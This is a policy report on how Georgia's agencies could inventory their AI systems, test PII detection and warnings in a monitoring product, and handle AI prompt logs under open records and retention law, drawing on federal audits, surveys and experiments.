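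Those figures measure mistakes in the entries agencies submitted, not how many systems they left out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is more useful here because the auditors also looked for AI missing from the inventory. The IRS listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 by June 2025. Much of the increase was real, since the IRS started 84 of the 126 after May 2022. But 43 uses had begun before August 2022 and did not reach the internal inventory until 2023 or later, so the first list probably missed most of the AI the IRS was using or developing.

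Among later entries, another 27 uses reached the inventory several months after they began, and 11 took at least a year. One late entry was a system for identifying possible insider threats among users of IRS systems. Work on it began in November 2022, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. For example, more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The IRS reviewed each entry in 2024 but stopped in early 2025 after losing staff. It then accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn that a system exists, but nobody could judge the system's risks from such an entry.

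The more serious omissions involved contractors. ID.me, which verifies people's identities online, uses AI, including biometric identification, to check taxpayers for the IRS. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that the service used AI. The agency's Criminal Investigation unit had also left out several contracted tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. Its officials knew about those tools but found the federal rules on commercial products unclear and were wary of revealing information to people outside law enforcement.

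Darwin Govern might have detected the investigators' tools if the investigators opened them in a browser and the tools were in Darwin's registry. It would have been little help with ID.me, because taxpayers use that service on their own phones and computers. Even monitoring every IRS laptop might not have revealed that the service involved AI.

The IRS could have looked for AI in its contracts instead, but as of May 2025 its procurement staff had not reviewed existing contracts for it. The staff warned that keyword searches might miss some AI, because contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants and not the technology. A contract might call for verifying applicants' identities, for instance, without mentioning AI. An official who had tested such searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS also had contract software with an AI search function, which it had listed in its inventory.

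An agency that reports no AI may still be using it. The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not publish an inventory until March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit released that May. From 2021 to 2023 its officials believed they had no AI to report, according to ExecutiveGov. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported the AI it had publicly acknowledged using to detect fraud. The inventory published in 2026 had seven entries, all at an early stage, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. By then a short list may have been accurate, because the SBA had paused all its AI in March 2025 except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

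Federal agencies had a law, written instructions and outside auditors, and still missed important systems. Georgia's agencies could easily miss some too if they rely on an annual form. A small agency has less to check than the IRS, which has thousands of contracting documents to search. An office with 20 software products could ask all 20 suppliers about AI within a week or two.

### Georgia's two inventory bills

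Georgia's House of Representatives has passed two bills that would have made GTA compile an AI inventory every year, but both died in the Senate. The House passed House Bill 988 in February 2024, and the last recorded action was a second reading in the Senate that March, according to LegiScan's *GA HB988*. Its successor, House Bill 147, passed the House by 172 votes to 0 on 20 February 2025, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

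That March, Representative Brad Thomas, the bill's Republican sponsor, told a Senate committee, "Transparency is everything." Capitol Beat (2025) reported that the committee approved a version requiring GTA and local governments to develop plans for using AI and publish them online. The same committee approved a different version on 18 March 2026, but the bill went no further, and BillTrack50's *GA HB147* lists it as dead from 2 April. Its sponsors would need to introduce a new bill in 2027.

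No one in the House voted against the inventory, so it probably wasn't why the bill failed. The Senate committee had also added other subjects to the bill. In 2025 the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 147* substitute included rules on bonds for charter schools, and the 2026 version included rules on software licences.

The inventory itself changed between the two bills, as a comparison of the Georgia General Assembly's *Georgia House Bill HB988 Comm Sub / Bill* (2024) with the final version of the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 147* shows:

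| Subject | HB 988 (2024) | HB 147 (March 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Every AI system that an agency uses | Only systems that inform or materially support an agency's decisions |
| Details of each system | Name, vendor, uses, any impact assessment and role in decisions | Name, vendor, uses and any impact assessment |
| First inventory due | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2026 |
| GTA's AI policies due | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2027 |
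| Unlawful discrimination | The policies must prevent it | No mention |

The narrower inventory in HB 147 would have been shorter and easier to use. It would have included software that scores benefit claims for fraud but probably not a chatbot that rewords emails. However, agencies would have had to decide whether a system supported decisions before listing it, and the IRS's experience suggests that officials often misjudge what they have to report. HB 988 would have made agencies list every system and record its role in decisions. That would have taken more work, but a reviewer at GTA could have spotted a system that an agency had put in the wrong category.

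GTA can already require inventories under its own standards, but the bills would have given legislators an annual report and made the inventory a legal duty that a future CIO could not drop. The bills probably would not have applied to the courts, the universities or the departments of elected officers, because both would have added the duty to the chapter of state law that excludes those bodies from GTA's rules.

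The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 455*, also from 2026, proposed instead that a 16-member commission inventory all AI in state agencies. GTA would provide only administrative support, although the state CIO would have a seat. The attorney general, secretary of state and labor commissioner would also have seats, which might have made their departments more willing to take part.

The closest thing to a statewide list is the catalogue of generative AI that GTA promised in SS-25-001. GTA wrote that the catalogue would "promote transparency", but the standard sets no date for it and does not require GTA to publish it. The state website's catalogue of approved tools does not show which tools agencies actually use.

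Individual agencies sometimes disclose the AI they use. A spokesman for the state's teacher retirement system told Grady Newsource, a student newsroom at the University of Georgia, that members could interact with Microsoft Copilot and that the communications staff used AI features in Canva and Adobe products. GTA had approved all these uses. The design software is an example of embedded AI that an agency knows about and has cleared.

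### Surveys of state technology officials

NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) covers nearly every state, with answers from 51 state and territory CIOs in the summer of 2025. When NASCIO asked what their states had put in place for generative AI, 84% chose "inventory and documenting uses in agencies and applications". This is limited evidence that governments know what AI they use, because a CIO could choose this answer after only starting a spreadsheet, and the question did not cover whether the list was complete or had been checked.

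Only 41% of the CIOs said their states required software providers to make disclosures about generative AI. At least 43% therefore came from states with some kind of inventory but no such requirement. Those states could easily repeat the IRS's mistake with ID.me.

NASCIO also asked whether employees in the CIO's own organisation used generative AI tools in their daily work. The share answering yes rose from 53% in 2024 to 82% in 2025. This is good evidence that AI spread quickly through state IT departments, but weak evidence of how many people used it, because a CIO could answer yes if only a few employees did. IT staff also differ from caseworkers and permit clerks, so the results may not apply to them. NASCIO acknowledged that anyone can get hold of the technology, "sanctioned or otherwise", but the question did not separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

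Only 2% of the CIOs were unsure of the answer. The rest may have been right, because it is fairly easy to know whether anyone in your own department uses AI. It is much harder to know which accounts people use or what is happening in 84 other agencies.

An earlier survey, sent in May 2024 by NASTD, an association of state technology directors, asked more directly about completed inventories. The central IT authorities of 42 states replied, and 67% of them had completed an inventory of the AI applications they were using, Government Technology reported. California and New York were among the eight states that did not reply. The rise from 67% to 84% a year later may not show progress, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions, and completing an inventory is a higher standard than having one under way.

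The 2026 figures show how states manage AI more than whether they know which AI their agencies use. In NASCIO's 2026 CIO survey, 78% of respondents had an AI governance framework, up from 65% a year earlier, StateScoop reported. In NASCIO's separate survey of state AI officials, 56% said their states had no dedicated AI budget. An inventory needs staff to get answers from agencies and correct the entries, and the IRS stopped its reviews when it lost the staff to do them.

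NASCIO and Deloitte (2026) run a separate survey of state security chiefs every two years. SecureWorld's *State CIOs, CISOs Issue Distress Signal on AI, Limited Resources* quoted a comment from the 2026 edition that "uncoordinated adoption" had outpaced formal security guidelines and left the state "in a reactive position". This one comment supports Darwin's account of the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

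All these respondents were officials describing their organisations. To estimate unapproved use in Georgia, GTA would need to ask a random sample of employees about their own use. It could ask, "In the past seven days, have you used an AI tool for work through an account that your agency did not give you?" This would work better than "Do you use unapproved AI?" because many employees do not know what their agency has approved, and a short period is easier to remember. A separate question could test whether employees know the policy.

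Some employees would still hide their use, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers who study sensitive behaviour sometimes address this with a coin toss. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers yes on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes was due to the coin, but about half the sample will say yes for that reason. If 60% say yes in total, the extra 10 percentage points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees used such an account. The method needs a larger sample than an ordinary question because the coin adds random variation.

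### What each method misses

GTA could learn about AI use from agencies, employees, devices or contracts, and each has different gaps:

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inventory | Planned systems, each system's purpose and the official responsible | AI that officials do not recognise, forget or think is exempt |
| Employee survey | Use on personal phones and the reasons for it | Features that staff do not notice, and use they forget or hide |
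| Device monitoring | AI tools that staff open on managed laptops | Personal phones, suppliers' servers and tools the software does not recognise |
| Contract review | AI that suppliers disclose | Free accounts, features that arrive after signing and AI that the contract does not mention |

Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how many tools are missing from both. Suppose an agency's own inventory has 40 AI tools, Govern detects 60, and 24 appear on both lists. The inventory then includes 24 of Govern's 60, or 40%. If it includes the same share of all the agency's tools, the agency has about 100. The two lists together cover 76 different tools, so about 24 would be on neither.

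Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. It works only if being on one list does not make a tool more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful for AI tools. Popular tools such as ChatGPT tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. AI on a supplier's server may have almost no chance of appearing on either list. GTA could therefore treat 100 as a likely minimum, and an agency that claimed to know about all its AI would need to justify that claim.

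The lists must also count the same thing. The IRS had one entry for an AI system that helped select tax returns for audit in three contexts. GAO thought the entry should be split because each use affected different taxpayers and carried its own risks, but IRS officials disagreed. Govern might not detect such a system, but if it did, it would presumably count it as one tool.

A count of AI systems can also change because the definition of AI changed. The federal government required agencies to include all regression models, a common statistical technique for making predictions, in their 2023 inventories but not in their 2024 ones, so an agency could have listed fewer systems while still using all of them. Georgia's count could rise for the same reason, because GTA's current AI policy defines AI more broadly than the 2025 version. If GTA reports more AI systems next year, it should show how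 many of the additional systems the old definition would have covered.

### Why one system can matter more than fifty

Even an accurate count of AI systems is a poor measure of harm. For example, a benefits agency might have 50 AI writing assistants and one AI system that decides who qualifies for food assistance. If the eligibility system handles 200,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, 2,000 households lose help they are entitled to.

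The writing assistants make more mistakes. Staff use them for 500,000 emails a year, and 1% of these, or 5,000, contain an error. Most errors are harmless, such as a clumsy sentence, but a few are serious. A resident who receives the wrong deadline, for example, could also lose her benefits. If one error in 50 is that serious, the assistants harm 100 households a year.

An inventory built mainly from device monitoring could easily list all 50 of the agency's assistants but omit the eligibility system. It would cover 98% of the agency's AI tools but miss the source of 95% of the harm. GTA would still consider the agency a success if it judged visibility by the share of tools it had found.

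The example leaves out privacy. An employee who pastes case files into a personal chatbot account can expose the private information of thousands of people. GTA therefore still has good reason to look for unapproved writing tools, but it should not spend the same effort on every tool it finds.

GTA can already set priorities using SS-25-001, which defines a high-risk use as one that could affect legal rights, access to benefits, public safety or public trust. The standard covers only generative AI, but GTA could extend the definition to all AI and require agencies to mark high-risk systems in their inventories.

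GTA could also start by asking each agency which software helps decide who gets a benefit, a licence or an inspection, and then ask the suppliers whether that software uses AI. Officials who do not know that a product contains AI will leave it off an AI inventory, as happened with ID.me, but they are much more likely to know which software they use for these decisions.

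## What experiments show about detecting sensitive data and warning users

To protect residents' data, Govern has to find unapproved chatbots and recognise a Social Security number or a medical detail in a prompt. If an agency sets it only to warn, the employee also has to heed the warning. Researchers have tested comparable detectors and warnings, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of Govern.

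### How software recognises personal data

According to its documentation, Govern detects sensitive data by matching text patterns. This is fast, and administrators can see why a rule matched. But names, addresses and life stories have no fixed format to match.

A trained entity recogniser learns from texts in which people have marked the names, addresses and numbers. It uses the surrounding words, so it can learn that "Savannah" is a person in "Savannah called about her benefits" and a city in "she moved to Savannah".

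To build a language-model classifier, a developer gives a general AI model a written definition of private information and instructs it to check whether a prompt contains any. It might flag the description of the widow who lost her job at the town's only sawmill. It usually needs more computing power, and the agency has to trust the model's operator with the prompt.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) presents a detector that uses all three methods in turn. The patterns and the entity recogniser together found only 36% of 831 values that were sensitive because of their context. In a separate check of 60 examples, the language model identified 39 of the 40 sensitive ones and raised no false alarms on the 20 harmless ones. That check is too small to give reliable error rates, and the text came from AI agents' messages, not employees' prompts. Still, the difference is large enough to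 suggest that a detector based on patterns would miss much of what makes a case file identifiable.

### How false alarms add up

Researchers usually judge a detector by its recall, the share of prompts containing PII that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain PII. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many wrong alerts, because most prompts are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose state employees write 100,000 prompts and 1% of them, or 1,000, contain PII. A detector with 95% recall catches 950 and misses 50. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless prompts, so about half its alerts are wrong. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others show what happens with fewer false alarms:

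| False-alarm rate | Recall | PII prompts caught | PII prompts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 950 | 50 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 950 | 50 | 495 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 950 | 50 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 800 | 200 | 99 | 89% |

The last row is included because a detector with fewer false alarms usually misses more real PII. Both happen when an administrator requires more confidence before the software flags a match. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the detector in the first row creates 97 hours of work and the one in the last row creates 45, but the detector in the last row lets four times as many PII prompts through.

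Precision also depends on how common PII is. Harmonic Security, a data protection startup, found sensitive data in 8.5% of the workplace prompts it analysed in late 2024, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). The figure comes from a vendor and covers legal and financial material as well as PII. If the same rate applied in Georgia, about 90% of the warnings from the detector in the first row would be correct, with the same software.

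The same effect can make a good test score misleading. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared how well language models detected private disclosures in 2,250 messages written by AI agents. GPT-4o had 99% precision and 84% recall, while the newer GPT-5.5 had 78% precision and 98% recall. About 17% of the messages contained a disclosure. If only 1% of prompts contained one, and the models made mistakes at the same rates, GPT-4o's precision would fall to about 84% and GPT-5.5's to about 15%.

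### Where detectors make mistakes

Few public tests use real workplace prompts, because those prompts contain the data researchers need to protect. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026), who both work for Cisco, compared their own detector with three others, using real chatbot conversations for part of the test. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 conversations for each type of identifier, then measured its recall on two sets of largely synthetic text.

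Cisco's detector recognised 92% of the texts with Social Security numbers in one set and 99% in the other. NVIDIA's detector recognised 49% and 98%. NVIDIA had trained its detector on other data from the same collection as the second set, which probably explains much of the gap between its two scores. A vendor's score on text similar to its training data may therefore be a poor guide to how well its product would work on Georgia's benefits files.

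The 0.1% limit applied separately to each of 12 types of identifier, so a product that looked for all 12 could raise false alarms on up to 1.2% of conversations. At that rate, more than half its alerts would be wrong if 1% of prompts contained PII. Hsu and Berlin's detector also missed more identifiers in some languages than in others. On the identifiers they compared across languages, it found at least 97% in Spanish but only about two thirds in Telugu.

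Scores also depend on what counts as PII. One dataset's original labels treated "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin removed labels like this one. When they scored the same detector output against the original labels, recall for Social Security numbers fell from 92% to 24%. Before testing any product, GTA would have to decide whether an unexplained nine-digit number counts as PII.

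Names and postal addresses are harder to detect than numbers. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's publicly released detector, Privacy Filter, and several others. In English customer-support messages, Privacy Filter found 84% of the personal details, but only 46% of what it flagged was correct. In synthetic medical text, it found 82%, and 32% of what it flagged was correct. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for email addresses in the support messages but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses.

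Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it matched the exact characters, so finding most of an address counted as an error. That is a fair test for redaction, because a partial match may leave some of the address in the prompt, but it is too strict for a warning. The labels in test data can also be wrong. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes many apparent mistakes on another dataset that were really labeling errors.

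Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, is closer to Govern's documented method because it relies partly on patterns. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio found every Social Security number in two test sets. But in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, it found only 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results probably differ because Social Security numbers have a fixed format, unlike many other sensitive details.

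Such tools can also flag ordinary numbers as sensitive. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio's precision on maths tutoring chats was only 25% because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Some language models found a similar share of the real PII with up to 90% fewer false alarms. A pattern-based product could have the same problem with benefits files, which are full of payment amounts, dates and reference numbers.

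Language models have been getting better at recognizing names. In an addendum to *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), researchers reported that Gemini 3.0 models found 92% to 93% of names that are easy to mistake for something else, with no false detections. Weaknesses that language models showed in 2025 tests may be gone by the time GTA buys or renews a product.

### What GTA would need to test in Govern

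None of these results gives Govern's error rates. Darwin AI acknowledges that generic patterns "flag too much" but publishes no precision or recall figures. The certifications on Carahsoft's product page concern the security of Darwin's systems, not the accuracy of its detection. The company's count of redactions does not show how much PII Govern missed.

GTA could measure precision fairly easily by having staff read a random sample of alerts. Recall is harder to measure because missed PII produces no alert. In the hypothetical example with a 1% false-alarm rate, only 50 of the 98,060 unflagged prompts contain PII, so staff reading them at random would have to read about 2,000 on average to find one.

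Writing test prompts about invented residents would be more efficient. If GTA put 500 prompts containing fake PII through Govern and Govern caught 475, the state could be fairly confident that recall on prompts like those was between 93% and 97%. The prompts would need to resemble real casework, including letters in Spanish, handwritten forms and descriptions that identify someone without a name. GTA should report recall separately for each kind of PII, since an overall figure could hide poor recall on medical details if recall on Social Security numbers was perfect.

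### Warnings inside a chatbot

Even perfect detection achieves little if the employee ignores the warning and sends the data anyway. The experiment closest to Govern's pop-ups is reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). Ten computer science students used a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, without being told that the study was about privacy. The first session had no warnings. In the second, a panel appeared when a student tried to send personal details. It listed the details and offered to remove or replace them.

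Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no concern for privacy. When the panel was on, nine tried to send sensitive details. Three of them anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent everything unchanged. Four students began removing some details by hand before they pressed send.

The panel had a weaker effect on information it did not flag, such as bank account and insurance numbers. Only one student looked for such details and removed them. Four others noticed some or realised there might be more, but did nothing. If Govern reliably flagged Social Security numbers and nothing else, caseworkers might likewise assume that the rest of a file was safe to send.

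One of the students admitted to being more careful with her own details than with someone else's, which would be a problem in a benefits office. Another stopped anonymising after telling the chatbot not to train on his content. State employees might likewise become less careful in the official ChatGPT workspace.

This is encouraging evidence that a warning at the right moment can change what people do, but it can't show how often it would work on state employees. The study had only ten participants, a researcher was observing them, and the panel recognised every planted item of the types it covered. All ten did the session without warnings first, so practice could explain part of the change. In a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) surveyed students again at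 least a week later, but a survey can't show whether they still protected data while working.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) used a browser extension to follow people's normal use of ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks. The extension showed warnings only in the second week, and they were about risky answers rather than PII. Participants earned a bonus for giving feedback on the warnings, so they had a reason to pay attention that a busy caseworker would not have.

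### Repeated warnings and workplace training

People respond less to warnings they see often, which is called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes brain-scan experiments in which the response weakened the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with repetition. The response recovered after a break, and changing the look of the warning slowed the decline. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) summarizes quantitative studies, most of which found that people dismiss security and privacy notices more often than experts would like.

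Poor detection would make this worse. If half of Govern's pop-ups are wrong, an employee who ignores them will be right half the time. Agencies could vary the wording and appearance of the pop-ups, but reducing false alarms would probably help more.

Training is the other obvious way to change behaviour, and it has been tested in much larger experiments. Most of them concern phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial in which UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Employees in four randomly assigned groups saw training material if they clicked the link, while a control group saw only an error page.

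Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, under 2% clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

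Ho and colleagues also used the trial to examine the hospital's compulsory annual security course. They found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and whether they clicked. This comparison was not randomised, and it can't show how people would behave if they had never taken the course.

In an earlier 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training after a simulated attack could make people more likely to fall for another. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. But as Ho and colleagues point out, trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences for future failures, so the reminder may have mattered more than the training content.

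The main counterexample is *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reported a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of simulated attacks with immediate feedback. The researchers acknowledged that they had not fully ruled out other explanations, such as about a quarter of employees being on leave in any given week of one period.

The hospital trial is fairly relevant to Georgia because it included finance, human resources and administrative staff as well as doctors and nurses. But a phishing email tries to deceive the employee, whereas a caseworker who pastes a letter into ChatGPT does so deliberately and may not think of it as risky. The phishing training also came after the mistake, while Govern can intervene before the data leaves the laptop. The trials are therefore a better guide to how well GTA's online AI courses will work than to how well pop-ups will. A high completion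 rate for those courses would be weak evidence that staff were protecting PII.

### Warning, redacting or blocking

The table applies three of Govern's responses to the hypothetical 100,000 prompts, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It assumes that employees heed half the correct warnings, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Response | PII prompts stopped or redacted | PII prompts sent unchanged | Effect on the 990 harmless prompts |
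|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 475 | 525 | The employee sees a needless message |
| Redact | 950 | 50 | The prompt loses text that it may need |
| Block | 950 | 50 | The employee has to rewrite the prompt or request an exception |

A redacted prompt may still identify someone, as the widow's could, even though redacting and blocking look equally protective here. Redaction can also damage the prompt in ways that are hard to notice. If Govern redacts a payment reference as a Social Security number, ChatGPT may still produce a plausible summary without it, whereas a block would make the mistake obvious.

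More thorough redaction also removes more useful text. In one example from *RedacBench* (2026), a work email redacted by an AI model scored 54% for security and 68% for usefulness. A second pass raised security to 60% but cut usefulness to 63%. Some tasks also require personal details. A caseworker who asks about an age limit needs to include the resident's age, but not her Social Security number. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests this distinction, and language models were much better at finding personal data than at judging which of it the question required.

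Several students in the chatbot experiment had practical complaints about redaction. One kept the names in a contract because the chatbot needed to tell two people apart. The same problem would arise in a benefits case about a household of five if the software replaced every name with the same label. Consistent labels such as "Parent 1" and "Child 2" would keep the household members distinguishable.

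GTA's SS-25-001 prohibits staff from entering PII without formal approval, but a warning they can dismiss would leave compliance up to them. Blocking or redacting therefore seems sensible for Social Security numbers, where detection works best. For names and addresses, where false alarms are more common, an agency could start with warnings and a quick way to report mistakes, but it would need other checks to make sure staff followed the rule.

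GTA could test how well warnings work by randomly choosing which employees see them, while Govern blocks Social Security numbers for everyone. If 1% of prompts normally contained PII, each group would need to write roughly 35,000 prompts for GTA to reliably detect a fall to 0.8%. Two groups of 250 people, each person writing ten prompts a day, would reach that number in 14 working days. GTA would need somewhat more prompts because one person's prompts tend to be alike, and it should run the experiment for several months to see whether employees start ignoring the warnings.

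## Recorded prompts under public records law, staff privacy and security

When Govern logs a caseworker's prompt, the agency gains a record it may have to keep, search for and release to the public. Darwin AI warned in its briefing with Nancy Rainosek that every interaction with an AI tool may produce such a record. Darwin was writing about tools the security team doesn't know about, but the warning applies equally to Govern's own logs.

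### Prompts under the Open Records Act

Georgia's Open Records Act defines public records broadly. The definition includes computer-based information that an agency prepares and maintains or receives, as well as records that a private company holds on the agency's behalf. A prompt that a caseworker writes for her job would therefore probably qualify, whether the copy is in ChatGPT Enterprise or on Darwin's servers. The Georgia Technology Authority is a little more cautious in SS-25-001, which says that AI content used in official communications or policymaking "may be subject to" the records laws and tells agencies to prepare for possible disclosure.

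An agency generally has three business days to produce the records or explain when it will. It can withhold only the parts that an exemption covers, and must release the rest. The exemptions most likely to matter for prompts are:

- **Personal details:** Social Security numbers, bank details, and medical and insurance information.
- **Confidential case files:** benefits records that other state or federal laws protect.
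- **Legal advice:** communications between an agency and its lawyers.
- **Investigations:** records of pending police investigations.
- **Security:** certain security plans and vulnerability assessments.

The widow from the sawmill town would still be identifiable with numbers redacted, so her agency would need to rely on the confidentiality of her case file to withhold the rest.

Alert logs are harder to classify. An entry showing which rule blocked which file could help someone avoid the rule, so an agency might argue that the security exemption applies. But the legislature wrote that exemption before agencies had AI alert logs, and a court might not accept that a list of blocked uploads is a security plan.

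Reviewing prompts before release also takes time. In January, the Georgia AI Advisory Council (2026) reported that more than 200 ChatGPT Enterprise pilot licences were in use and more than 6,500 messages had been sent. At one minute per message, a request for all of them would take about 108 hours to review. That is manageable for a pilot, but a statewide log would be far larger.

### The search for a retention rule

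Georgia decides how long agencies must keep a record by its content. The 23 administrative categories in Georgia Archives' *State Government Records Retention Schedule* do not mention AI, so agencies have to fit prompts and logs into older categories. The table shows some likely matches, none of them official:

| Existing category | How long to keep it | AI record that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Transitory correspondence | For its useful life | A request to shorten an email about parking |
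| General correspondence | 5 years | A chat that documents a formal decision on a routine matter |
| Administrative correspondence | Permanently | A chat in which a director develops a new policy |
| Notes used to write minutes | Until the body approves the minutes | An AI transcript of a meeting |
| Source material for an official speech | For its useful life | A request for talking points |
| Network and computer security | 1 year after the record is superseded or the employee leaves, once audits are complete | Govern's alert log |

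It is debatable whether a conversation with software counts as correspondence. One chat can also cover several categories, such as when an employee rewords an email about parking and then works on an inspection policy in the same window. Other states have the same difficulty. Washington State Archives tells agencies in *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) that AI records have no single retention period, because retention depends on a record's content and function.

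Georgia's AI Advisory Council discussed the problem on 15 January 2026. Its slides list three trends in how governments handle AI logs:

- **Transitory by default:** An agency treats a chat as short-lived unless there is a reason to keep it. This needs the least storage, but the agency could delete the prompt behind a benefits letter before the resident appeals.
- **Manual declaration:** Employees mark the chats that count as lasting records. They can forget, and anyone who has used AI improperly has a reason not to mark the chat.
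- **Classification:** Staff or software sort chats into retention categories. This fits Georgia's schedule best, but sorting thousands of chats by hand is slow and software will misfile some.

Georgia's standard, SS-25-001, complicates the first option because it requires a record of each chat but sets no period for keeping it. An agency that deleted ordinary chats after 30 days would have only about a month of them for its annual audit. Keeping all chats for a little over a year, and longer where the content requires it, would avoid this gap and give staff time to correct misfiled chats.

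The council also planned a policy on meeting recordings, including who should check an AI transcript and how long to store it. Its May slides list an update from a working group on AI logs, followed by "next steps". The official meeting page (Georgia AI Advisory Council, 2026) gives the agenda but no outcome, and the council has not published a decision since.

The council can't settle the matter alone because a separate committee reviews and approves retention schedules, according to Georgia Archives' *State Records Committee*. The notice for the committee's April meeting (Georgia State Records Committee, 2026) listed schedules for five public bodies and standards for digital imaging, but nothing on AI. A new category for AI logs would need the committee's approval, so GTA could probably act faster by advising agencies on how to use the existing categories.

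Until then, a vendor's default settings may determine which records are kept. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) warns cities that if chat logs are public records, a vendor's automatic deletion of them after 30 days is a problem. It advises IT departments to document where each tool stores data, whether it deletes outputs automatically and how to export them. In GS-25-001, the Georgia Technology Authority recommends that employees save prompts and responses outside the AI tool. This preserves the record if the vendor deletes its copy, but it also creates another copy of any sensitive text that someone has to secure.

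### The Everett and Bellingham chat logs

People began requesting these records soon after ChatGPT became popular. In April 2023, Terse asked the Seattle Police Department for every ChatGPT session its employees had conducted on city-owned devices since 1 March (*ChatGPT chat history*, 2023).

The best-documented release came from requests by the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, which asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs. Sanford (2025) reported in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that they received thousands of pages. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully. The cities redacted some chats, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation.

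Staff used most of the chats for mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarising meeting notes and softening the tone of emails. Other chats were closer to government decisions. Planners in both cities used ChatGPT to update their comprehensive plans, which guide future development, and Everett's council later approved text that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output.

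Sanford used the logs to compare what officials published with what the chatbot had written. Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a letter urging him to co-sponsor a bill on police drones, and the chatbot had written all of it from a three-sentence prompt. About half the sentences in a grant letter from Bellingham's mayor fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, even though Everett's IT department had given staff a written rule in July 2024 to label AI material released to the public for policy decisions.

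The recorded prompts also contained evidence of human review. When ChatGPT analysed 29 public comments on Everett's plan and reported significant concern about rapid development, an employee objected that the comments seemed to support more housing. Other staff caught an invented state law and a reference to a document that did not exist. A log of only the time, user and tool would not have captured this review.

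A Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for help steering a large city contract to a preferred vendor, and the city opened an independent investigation after reporters uncovered the messages, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026).

The release also had gaps. It included no chats from elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used both ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT had not saved her conversations because she had not logged in. Lund said that the work was "transitory" and that she now makes sure to log in. Some of the released logs end with employees asking ChatGPT how to export their history, probably after learning of the request. The cities therefore seem to have relied partly on employees to retrieve their own records, and an employee with something to hide could have deleted a chat first. A central log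 would make that harder, which is a good argument for software such as Govern.

### What staff lose when an employer keeps their prompts

Employees might object because the same logs include personal requests. One employee asked for help declining a birthday invitation because they felt "peopled out". Others used ChatGPT to write cover letters for new jobs, essays for a college class or messages to someone with a sick relative. One manager wanted advice on helping an employee with ADHD, so the log contained health information about a person who had not used ChatGPT.

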